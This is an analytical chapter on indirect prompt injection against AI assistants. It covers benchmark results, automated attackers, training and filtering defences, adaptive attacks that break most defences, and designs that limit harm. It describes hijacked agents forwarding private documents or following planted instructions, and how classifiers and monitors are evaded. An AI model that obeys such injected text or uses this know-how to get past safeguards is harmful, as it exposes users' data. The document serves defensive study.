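Both companies now report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The benchmark grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* Participants wrote injections against leading models. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept the attacks that worked across several models. It now runs them against new models.

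The scenarios cover coding, tool use, and computer use, in which the model operates a graphical interface with a mouse and keyboard. The attacker's goals are irreversible harmful actions, such as stealing or destroying data, compromising a system, or making a payment. The benchmark probably would not count the attack that Barracuda found in real phishing emails, because the assistant only had to vouch for the message in a false summary, which is not an action of that kind.

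Gray Swan does not work independently of the companies it tests. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the competition paper, along with staff of British and American government institutes. Their involvement probably made the scenarios more realistic, and it also means the developers know the test well.

### Success within fifteen attempts

Gray Swan estimates the chance of at least one success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts were independent of each other, the chance of at least one success within $k$ attempts would be

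$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

For Opus 5, Anthropic reports 0.2% for a single attempt. Independence then predicts

$$P_{15} = 1 - 0.998^{15} \approx 3.0\%,$$

but the reported figure is 2.0%. Rounding explains part of the gap. A rate of 0.15% would also appear as 0.2%, and it leads to about 2.2% after 15 attempts.

The remainder probably comes from differences between scenarios. The published figure is an average over scenarios, and some are much harder for the attacker than others. With $n$ scenarios, where $p_i$ is the chance of success per attempt in scenario $i$, the average is

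$$\bar{P}_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[ 1 - (1 - p_i)^k \bigr].$$

This is never higher than the value the simple formula gives for the average $p$, because once an attacker has succeeded in a weak scenario, further successes there add nothing. The two are equal only if every scenario is equally hard.

As an extreme case, suppose that 27 of the 28 scenarios in the July version of the benchmark could never be broken, and that 5.6% of attempts on the last one succeeded. The average success rate for a single attempt would be 0.2%, as reported, and after 15 attempts it would be 2.1%, very close to the reported 2.0%. After 1,000 attempts it would have levelled off at 3.6%, because only one of the 28 scenarios can be broken. The simple formula gives about 86% for 1,000 attempts. The two accounts therefore give similar results for 15 attempts but very different ones for a persistent attacker,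 and the published figures are a poor basis for choosing between them.

Anthropic's computer-use test gives more direct evidence that successes cluster. In July the automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all, and succeeded against Opus 5 in 15 attempts (0.54%). All 15 successes were in one scenario, whereas a random spread would have put them in about nine. An older model shows the same pattern at a much higher rate. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the second figure would be almost exactly 100%. A figure of 78.6% would fit attacks succeeding in 11 of 14 scenarios and failing every time in the other three.

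Similar attacks also fail together, which makes repeated attempts less effective than the formula predicts. If a model ignores one email that pretends to come from the personnel department, it will probably ignore a reworded version. But an attacker who learns from each failure, as Radware's researchers did with ShadowLeak, can do better than the formula predicts. Gray Swan's benchmark cannot measure this effect, because people wrote its attacks before the new model existed.

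For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model until September, the gap is much wider. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time in the July test. If attempts were independent, at least one in 15 would succeed 38% of the time, but the reported figure is 20.0%. The lower figure means that successes were concentrated in the scenarios where Sol was weakest, so a user whose setup resembles one of those faces a much higher risk than the average rate.

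### Reported results

The benchmark changed during 2026. In September Anthropic reported on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in July. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra uses 1,810 attacks. These are the estimated success rates within 15 attempts:

| Model | 1,130 attacks (Anthropic, July) | 1,804 attacks (Anthropic, September) | 1,810 attacks (OpenAI, September) |
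|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – | 27.0% |

Fable 5's July figure comes from The Decoder's description of the chart in the card. The September rates for a single attempt were 0.1% for Fable 5.1 and 0.4% for Opus 5. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's September chart had rates between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts.

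The mail assistant works through tool calls, where Fable 5.1 had its lowest attack success rate, 0.0% within 15 attempts. The rate was 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in computer use. An assistant that reads mail from screenshots of a webmail page might therefore be considerably easier to attack than one that fetches the same messages through a mail tool, even if both run on the same model.

Such low rates are based on very few successful attacks. Anthropic counts five in 7,124 runs for Fable 5.1 in this benchmark, and a repeat of the test could easily produce two or ten. The difference between Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance, but a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two of the best models means very little.

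OpenAI also ran its own test with attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. It reports that 0.21% of these indirect injections succeeded against Astra, compared with 3.77% against Sol, a reduction by a factor of about 18. For direct injections, the success rate against Astra was 0.01%.

Another test in the same card resembles indirect injection, although OpenAI lists it under communication between agents. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board where earlier posts contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure does not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. Sol's failure rate in the card was 3.77%, 27% or 52%, depending on the test.

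Anthropic's most recent prompt injection results are for Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September. Anthropic reports in the summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) that its results were similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but that it was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

### Which figures cannot be compared

Three models in the table above have results from two versions of the benchmark, and all three did worse on the larger set. Opus 5's rate more than doubled, although no new version of the model was released. Comparing its July figure of 2.0% with GPT-6 Astra's September figure of 8.5% would therefore overstate the gap between them.

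The models were also tested with different safeguards. Gray Swan tested Astra with OpenAI's safeguards enabled, the Claude models without Anthropic's defences against injection, and other companies' models through their public services, which may have their own safeguards. This probably puts Claude at a disadvantage, so Fable 5.1's lead over Astra on two nearly equal sets of attacks is likely to be real. The ratio between 1.0% and 8.5% is much less certain because the sets are not identical.

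Participants in the original competitions often tailored their attacks to the model they were attacking, so a model that served as a target tends to do worse on the resulting benchmark than one that did not. Anthropic warned in July that its figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable for this reason. By September it had stopped reporting results for such models, which makes the comparison fairer and allowed it to include 670 more attacks.

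Sometimes the model named in the table did not answer the requests. Anthropic's September tests were its first to include classifiers that look for dangerous requests about hacking or biology and pass them to an earlier model. In one coding test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.26% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.8 had handled 95% of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% figure is arguably the right one for a customer, because the product includes the switch to the older model, but it is nearly worthless as a measurement of Fable 5.1.

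On the Gray Swan benchmark, the switch made little difference to Fable 5.1's rates, which were 0.06% when the older model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did. It also made little difference for Fable 5. The higher September rates are therefore more likely due to the new attacks than to the classifiers.

Published results can also contain simple mistakes. Anthropic's July card had separate rows for models with and without "thinking", the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Gray Swan later discovered that the runs labelled "without thinking" for the newest models had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. In computer use, the corrected rate for Opus 5 without thinking was 3.57%, not 0.39%. Anthropic disclosed the error, but anyone who had used the July table to choose a configuration would have relied on a rate about a ninth of the correct one.

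Alongside these injection results, neither company reports the share of user tasks the model completed during the attacks, which AgentDojo does measure. This makes it hard to tell how much of any improvement came from models simply becoming more reluctant to act on what they read.

### Why fixed attack sets overstate security

A fixed test set contains attacks that somebody has already found. Developers can study these attacks and train models against them. The attacks stay the same when a model learns to resist them, whereas a real attacker can keep looking for new ones. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, using GPT-5.1 as the target. The humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. A benchmark made only from the human attacks would have missed most of the weaknesses that GPT-Red found.

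Anthropic's September card contains an even clearer example. Its coding tests use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which practises on the 40 test scenarios against earlier models before facing the new one. Gray Swan had meanwhile trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports both, along with tests in computer use and browsing. The rates below are shares of attempts, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success:

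| Test | Opus 5, safeguards off | Opus 5, safeguards on | Fable 5.1, safeguards off | Fable 5.1, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Computer use | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
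| Browser use | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

All of these runs used thinking. The safeguards were detectors that inspected what the tools returned. In the browser test, they also included a check on the model's actions.

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios when only the attacker was improved. The earlier figure therefore reflected the attacker's limits at least as much as the model's resistance. Even with the detectors on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in every scenario. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in that test came through the older model, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is a good sign, although those requests were not a random sample.

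Anthropic reasonably calls this a highly permissive threat model. Shade trains on the scenarios it later attacks and gets 200 attempts at each, whereas real attackers usually don't know the exact setup and risk detection with every try. A stranger who writes to an unfamiliar mail assistant is in a weaker position than Shade, but the test may be fairly realistic for an attacker who practises on their own copy of a widely sold assistant.

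The browser test has attracted the most optimistic reading. In July, Anthropic's full set of safeguards stopped every attack on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, and The Decoder wrote in a headline that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is a strong result, but it does not establish a rate of zero. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.23% at the usual 95% confidence level. Since successes cluster by scenario, it is safer to count scenarios, in which case up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. In September, Anthropic explained that the attacks in the 110-scenario version were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used unchanged on the newer ones. This makes the test a static benchmark, and Anthropic warns in the same card that such benchmarks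 can give "a false sense of security".

Security vendors have an interest in showing that models are vulnerable. PromptArmor, which sells protection against prompt injection, has a benchmark called *FrontierBreach* that generates attacks for long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company calls it the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Still, if the claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon is another model that looked invulnerable until somebody tried a different set of attacks.

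Fixed sets of attacks can also make a model look worse than it would in ordinary use. Gray Swan keeps only attacks that worked against several models, so its collection is much stronger than an average criminal's attacks would be. A model's attack success rate on the benchmark is probably higher than the rate for a randomly chosen malicious email, but lower than the rate for the best email a patient attacker could find.

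### Real applications

Benchmarks use applications that researchers built for testing. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a study from CISPA, a German research centre for information security, instead tested 37 real applications with 185 injected tasks and 21 ways of wording the attack. It used 143,745 queries, which equals 37 × 185 × 21, so it appears to have run every combination once.

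Researchers found real applications more vulnerable than the ones used in studies, so a benchmark score is not an upper limit on the risk. Simple attack instructions were more effective than complex ones, which suggests that attacks take less skill than elaborate published examples imply. The defences they tried, which either added warnings to the prompt or changed the model, had limits.

Some earlier evidence suggests the opposite, since the surrounding code or prompt weakened some of the attacks that Greshake, Liu and their colleagues tried. These results may not conflict, because applications differ so much in what surrounds the injected text. Testing each combination with a single query gives a good average over many applications but is weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could do to any one of them. A company with its own mail assistant would learn more from testing that assistant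 with its real prompt and tools and a mock mailbox than from any published average.

### What a low rate means for a busy mailbox

The attack success rate applies only to the malicious messages that reach an assistant, not to the thousands of messages it may read in a year. If each attack independently has a 0.1% chance of success and the assistant reads 15 malicious emails in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1.5%. That chance rises to 9.5% for 100 such emails and 63% for 1,000. If successful attacks cluster among a few users with weak setups, the last two figures would be lower for most users and higher for those few. If an attacker improves with each attempt, both figures would be higher for everyone.

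If an attacker sends the same email to 100,000 assistants, a 0.1% success rate means it would succeed against 100 of them on average. Whether the attempts are independent affects the spread around this average but not the average itself. Copies of the same email sent to the same product tend to succeed or fail together, so the email is more likely to succeed against almost none of the assistants or a great many than against about 100. A provider could therefore see no successful attacks for months and then thousands in a day.

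The rate also does not measure severity, since a test may count a deleted reminder and a stolen tax return as one success each. Anthropic reports that the successful browser attacks in its September test were all in low-severity scenarios, which matters at least as much as the 2.64% rate for Fable 5.1 without safeguards. For the mail assistant, the most important figure is how often attacks reach the tax documents, and an average over coding, browsing and office tasks does not show this.

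Tests need a very large number of attempts to establish that an attack success rate is very low. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in a million succeeds, a tester would need about three million independent attempts with no successes. Gray Swan's result for Fable 5.1 comes from 7,124 runs, which share 1,804 attacks and so are not all independent.

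## Training models to ignore injected instructions, and filtering what they read

A developer can try to lower the attack success rate by training the model further, so that it keeps to the user's request when an email contains a different one. Another option is to add software that marks or filters fetched text before the model reads it, or checks the model's tool calls before they run.

### Ranking instructions by source

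*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and five co-authors at OpenAI, proposed ranking the system prompt above the user and the user above fetched text, and training models to follow the higher-ranked instruction whenever two conflict. It compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. OpenAI has since split the top level into a system message from OpenAI and, below it, a developer message from whoever builds the application. The user ranks next, followed by tool output. In this scheme, the mail assistant's system prompt is a developer message.

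The rule has an exact form in the work of Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*. Start with the set $S_0$ of everything the model could answer, and work down the levels from the top. If $L_i$ contains the answers that obey level $i$, then

$$S_i = S_{i-1} \cap L_i$$

as long as the two sets share at least one answer. If they share none, the rule skips that level and $S_i = S_{i-1}$.

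A lower-level instruction therefore counts only if the model can follow it without violating a higher-level one. If the developer has told the mail assistant to send nothing unless the user asks, the stranger's request for the tax documents conflicts with that instruction, and the model should ignore the request. Without that instruction, there is no strict conflict, because the assistant could both write the summary and forward the documents. Read literally, the rule would then allow the stranger's request. A rule for settling conflicts is poorly suited to an attack that can leave the user's task untouched. OpenAI still treats tool output as untrusted and trains its models to resist such requests.

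IH-Challenge is a set of training tasks for this ranking. Each task has a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a short Python program that grades the response. The instruction might be to include the word "kiwi" in every answer or never to reveal a PIN. During training, an attacking model fills the slot. It drafts a message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, receives the grade, and revises the draft until its budget runs out. The model being trained then answers the final message several times and receives a reward for each answer that follows the high-priority instruction.

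The tasks are deliberately trivial so that a failure reflects the ranking and not a lack of ability. A program grades the responses because models can learn to fool an AI judge. A model could still score well by refusing whenever it sees a password. Guo and colleagues therefore specify in some tasks that the password is not confidential, and they count refusing to give it as a failure.

After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model's science and mathematics scores hardly changed, but its answers became slightly less appealing, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%. Although the training tasks look nothing like handling email, the trained model also reached the maximum score on OpenAI's internal test for injections in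 tool output, which used fixed attacks.

### Separate channels and preferred answers

*StruQ* (2024) comes close to the interface Willison wanted in 2022, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A front end puts the user's request and the fetched text into separate fields, and the developers train the model to take instructions only from the request field. A training example contains a request, a document with a planted instruction, and the answer the model should give if that instruction were not there, and training raises the probability of that answer.

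SecAlign adds an example of what not to do. For an attacked input $p_a$, the training data contain a preferred answer $y^+$, which does what the user asked, and a rejected answer $y^-$, which follows the planted instruction. Meta-SecAlign, the 2025 successor, uses the same kind of pair. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, give the formula for this training. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before training, $\pi_0$. Let $r(y)$ be the probability that $\pi_\theta$ gives answer $y$ to the attacked input, divided by the probability that $\pi_0$ does. Training then minimises

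$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{r(y^+)}{r(y^-)} \right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, or the rejected one less likely.

The preferred answer is a summary rather than a refusal. A user whose mailbox contains an attack has still made a legitimate request, and if the assistant stopped work whenever it saw a suspicious email, any stranger could disable it by sending one.

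### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained on a fixed collection of planted instructions may learn to ignore only those. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, is meant to supply new ones indefinitely. In each training round, the software starts an ordinary task and picks a tool result for GPT-Red to edit. The tools include Gmail and Google Calendar, so GPT-Red may edit the body of an email or the description of an event. It usually receives the user's latest message and the genuine result. It can test drafts on the defending model, and is sometimes given a record of everything the defender did in response. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider could not have carried out. If an attack passes, the defender continues its task from the altered result.

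GPT-Red gets a reward if its attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defender gets a reward only if it ignores the attack and completes the user's task, so it gets no reward for abandoning the task. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then updates both models. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computing power as it uses for this stage of training a production model.

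GPT-5.6 was the first model trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red, though OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and held out the stronger half for testing, along with some entire kinds of task. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out test, and 89% in the best case. When OpenAI reran the scenarios from the human competition with GPT-Red as the attacker, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. None of the original human attacks worked.

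Most of these tests use the attacker that also supplied the training data, so they are weaker evidence of robustness to other attackers. The human attacks are an exception, but people wrote them against older models. GPT-Red has also had less training with images and multi-turn attacks. OpenAI writes that robustness "remains far from solved". It continued to use the method in GPT-6 Astra, and the lower attack success rates in that model's system card suggest that the method was still producing gains.

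### Marking and scanning fetched text

Many companies build on a model they cannot retrain, so they need defences that work outside the model. One of the simplest is Microsoft's "spotlighting", a form of the delimiters and warnings that developers often put around fetched text. Spotlighting doesn't decide whether an email is malicious, so it raises no false alarms, but it also cannot block anything, and the model still receives every word.

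A classifier does decide. It is usually a small language model that developers have trained on ordinary text and known attacks. It reads the fetched text and returns a score, and if the score is too high, the application withholds the text. PromptGuard and PIGuard are two examples. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested these and other defences with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on AgentDojo's simulated accounts. The attack figures are averages over five fixed attacks, and the times are for AgentDojo's office tasks, which include mail and calendars:

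| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attack | Time per office task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% | 4.4 s |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% | 4.7 s |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% | 5.1 s |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% | 5.6 s |

Spotlighting had little downside but also little benefit. It barely changed the success rate of the most successful of the five attacks, which was 45.7% with spotlighting and 46.2% without it. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that, inside models, a passage's label mattered much less than its style.

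The classifiers stopped far more attacks, but they also kept the assistant from completing many of the user's tasks. PromptGuard cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.5% to 25.5%, because the application discarded the whole tool result when the classifier flagged it. If a mail search returns twelve messages as one result, a single malicious message can cause the application to discard the other eleven. An attacker might use this to hide a bank's warning.

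False alarms in clean text depend on the model as well as the classifier. With Qwen3-4B, the completion rate on clean tasks stayed about the same with either classifier, but with Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 40.2% to 32.0% with PromptGuard and to 35.1% with PIGuard. Even a low rate of false alarms matters in a mailbox, because nearly all mail is harmless. If a user receives 5,000 legitimate messages and 15 malicious ones in a year, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail would raise 50 false alarms, more than three for every attack.

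Larger detectors are not necessarily better. With DataSentinel, which uses a language model to look for injections, office tasks took 43.8 seconds each, ten times as long as with the unprotected assistant, and 23.4% of attacks still succeeded.

### Cleaning tool results

Discarding a whole result is wasteful when the assistant needs only a small part of it. To write to a colleague, an assistant needs one email address, but the contacts tool may also return a postal address, a description and a comment field in which somebody has planted text. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) have the model specify, before each tool call, what data the result should contain, in what format and within what limits. Another model call then extracts only the matching data from the result, so the assistant receives the email address without the comment.

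This does not help with summaries, because the assistant needs the whole email to write one. Yu and colleagues first show such text to a model and check whether the model tries to call a tool. If it doesn't, the text passes. Otherwise, the application can reject the text or have the model remove the part that prompted the call.

With both steps, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded on average across three models, while the assistants completed a moderate share of user tasks. The method needs no training, but it requires extra model calls for each tool result. The test used only three fixed attacks, and the model that does the cleaning also reads the untrusted text.

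The check on long emails probably flags some harmless messages and misses some attacks. An ordinary message that asks the user to send a report might prompt a tool call and look like an attack. A message designed to distort the summary, like those that Barracuda found, needs no tool call and would pass.

### Checking what caused a tool call

AttriGuard, by He, Zhu and colleagues, tests whether the user's request is enough to explain a tool call that the assistant has proposed, rather than judging the email itself. It repeats the step with the same history, but with the fetched text rewritten so that it keeps its information and no longer works as an instruction. If the assistant proposes essentially the same call again, AttriGuard lets it run. If the call disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard treats the original call as caused by the fetched text.

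In the mail example, the stranger's message prompts the assistant to make a call that forwards the tax documents. In the repeated step, the assistant's context still shows that a stranger mentioned tax documents but contains no instruction to send them, so the assistant should not make that call again. It should still make a call to open an attachment that the user asked about.

The software gives the repeated run the assistant's real past actions, because two runs that start alike may otherwise diverge for unrelated reasons. It prepares several versions of the fetched text, from lightly to heavily weakened, since heavy rewriting can remove facts the task needs. It compares the meaning of the calls rather than their exact wording, because a model rarely writes the same thing twice.

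AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack in tests with four models and two benchmarks. It reduced completion of ordinary tasks by about 3% and roughly doubled token use. It does not cover false summaries, which involve no tool call. False alarms seem most likely when a user asks the assistant to deal with the inbox, because a colleague's email may then be a legitimate reason to send a file. If the weakened version of that email no longer asks for the file, the call could disappear even though the user wanted it.

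### The Attacker Moves Second

Almost all these defences looked good against attacks written beforehand. In October 2025, 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), which tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to them. Two of the defences were aimed mainly at jailbreaks. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

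The attack success rate against Spotlighting rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with attacks adapted to the defense, and against Meta-SecAlign it rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. Three of the four classifiers, including PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, let more than 90% of attacks through, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Like AttriGuard, MELON runs the assistant a second time to see where a tool call came from. It failed against 76% of attacks, and against 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

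Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while automated search broke 69% of them.

The study gave attackers large amounts of computing power and, in the tests of classifiers, the classifier's own confidence score. A stranger emailing an unfamiliar assistant has neither. Nasr and colleagues say they were testing whether a defence can be broken, not how much work that takes, so the 96% figure does not estimate how often real emails would get past Meta-SecAlign. But the result means the original 2% reflected the choice of attacks more than the strength of the defence. They consider classifiers "limited" but still "useful", because classifiers are easy to add and they block unsophisticated attacks.

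### What training has gained since

A weakness of preference training is that it judges each answer as a whole. A hijacked assistant often carries out both the user's request and the injected one, summarising the mail and also forwarding the documents. Such an answer is neither a good $y^+$ nor a good $y^-$, and a single score does not identify which part was wrong.

Peng and colleagues score every token instead. During training, the model answers an input that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model sees the same input without the injection, and reports how likely it would have been to write each token $z_t$ of that answer. With $p_c$ for the clean input and $z_{<t}$ for the tokens already written, the feedback is

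$$A_t = \log \pi_0(z_t \mid p_c, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid p_a, z_{<t}).$$

The words of the summary are about equally likely with or without the stranger's request, so they score near zero. A copy of the model that never saw the request would be unlikely to write the words that forward the documents, so those words get a strongly negative score and training makes them less likely. This comparison is possible only in training, where the developers planted the injection themselves and can remove it.

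They trained Qwen3.6-27B in this way and compared it with versions trained by two other methods. The adaptive attack is PISmith, a language model that its developers train to attack one particular target, here with ten attempts per case. The text tests check whether the answer obeys the planted instruction:

| Training | Text, fixed attacks | Text, adaptive attack | AgentDojo, fixed attack | AgentDojo tasks completed without attack |
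|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, one score per answer | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD, a score for every token | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

The fall from 94.0% to 9.0% is large and came from a change in training alone, but the adaptive tests covered only text answers. He, Wang and colleagues later ran adaptive attacks on tool use against the same SecOPD model, with about 250 attempts on each of 40 tasks. The more successful of their two attacks hijacked 12 tasks (30%), compared with 28 tasks for the untrained model. They also measured a larger loss of ordinary usefulness, with the share of clean tasks completed falling from 93.8% to 84.5%. They were promoting a rival method, and 40 tasks is a small number, but the result suggests that the 9.0% figure was partly specific to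 the original test.

The same study tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is already trained to follow the instruction hierarchy. The stronger attack hijacked it in 37 of the 40 tasks. Being able to rank instructions evidently does not ensure that a model will follow the ranking under attack, at least for a small model from 2025.

SecOPD trains the model to reason as if the injection were not there, so the reasoning doesn't mention a suspicious email. Peng and colleagues warn that this could hinder other defences that check a model's reasoning for signs of attack.

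Defences around the model have improved too. He, Zhu and colleagues adapted the attack framework of Nasr and colleagues to attack their own defence, AttriGuard, and 6.6% of attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 as the model. Between 29.5% and 82.0% succeeded against the other defences they tested this way. However, they were testing their own system, and MELON's results also looked good until other people attacked it.

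### When more attacks make a weaker defence

In November 2026, He, Wang and colleagues reported that training a model against a better automated attacker does not always produce a better defence. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded at least once in 33.39% and produced 4,282.

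The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks not used in their training. When the training used reinforcement learning, the most effective attack succeeded in 47.5% of cases against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and in 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

They attribute this to repetition. Once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, it collects rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their program could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of examples may therefore teach the model to resist only a few tricks.

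To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack overrode the user's request, and reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list accounted for attacks from outside the collection. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or declined from early in training. The researchers' own attacker, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new strategy, reached about 0.6.

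The evidence for the main result is thin. The difference between 47.5% and 27.5% is between 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the team chose those 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them. The researchers ran the comparison in three more set-ups, with another model and another way of training. PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in two of them, by one task and two tasks, and the stronger defence in the third, by one task. Nobody has checked the scores for strategies against human judgement, and the researchers do not claim that repetition is the only cause.

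The largest collection for Qwen3-4B, with 8,299 attacks, came from the researchers' own attacker and gave the best defence in all four set-ups, so the study does not show that a large collection is harmful in itself. OpenAI had met the same problem while developing GPT-Red, which settled on a narrow class of attacks when it faced only one defender. OpenAI then trained GPT-Red against many different defenders, so that no single trick worked on all of them.

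PIPETTE, the complete method, combines the more varied attacks with token-by-token feedback and trains the model to check before each tool call whether the call serves the user's request. The two adaptive attacks hijacked zero to four of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. The attacker was a small model, and the researchers expect that an attacker with a larger budget could do better. A company choosing an assistant learns little from the claim "trained on thousands of successful attacks" unless the vendor can also say how many different kinds of attack there were.

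### How much assurance these methods give

Multiplying the failure rates of two defences gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. In that case, if training lets through 1% of attacks and a classifier misses 10%, the two together would let through 0.1%. But an attacker who can adapt will look for a message that defeats both, and Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters did not stop their attacks. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for mass mailings by people who know nothing about the assistant, though even there a plain, businesslike request may get past the model and the classifier for the same reason.

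These methods are still worth having. An assistant that follows one malicious email in a thousand will cause far less harm than one that follows one in three, and the better training methods achieve this with little loss of usefulness. But a new attacker can quickly change a measured rate, as happened with Meta-SecAlign, and a developer would also have to repeat the measurements after every change to the model, the classifier or the tools.

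Such measurements cannot show that an email from a stranger will never cause the assistant to send the tax documents. Training, classifiers, cleaning and AttriGuard all depend on how a model responds to text that the attacker wrote. Peng and colleagues therefore advise developers to restrict their agents' actions and access even if the model has had their training. Only a limit that holds whatever the model decides can guarantee that the assistant won't send the documents.

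## Designing assistants so that a successful injection does little harm

Developers can assume that injected text will sometimes mislead the model, and can use ordinary software to limit what the model is able to do when that happens. The application can enforce these limits because every tool call passes through it before reaching the mailbox.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle more strictly. Once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so they ask which more limited agents can.

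Meta's Rule of Two takes a capability away from the whole assistant. The designs below let the assistant keep all its capabilities but divide them among its parts, so that the part that reads a stranger's email can't send email.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the oldest of these designs, the dual-model pattern, seven months after Willison named prompt injection. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but has no access to untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. A controller between them, which is ordinary software, runs the tool calls and stores the results.

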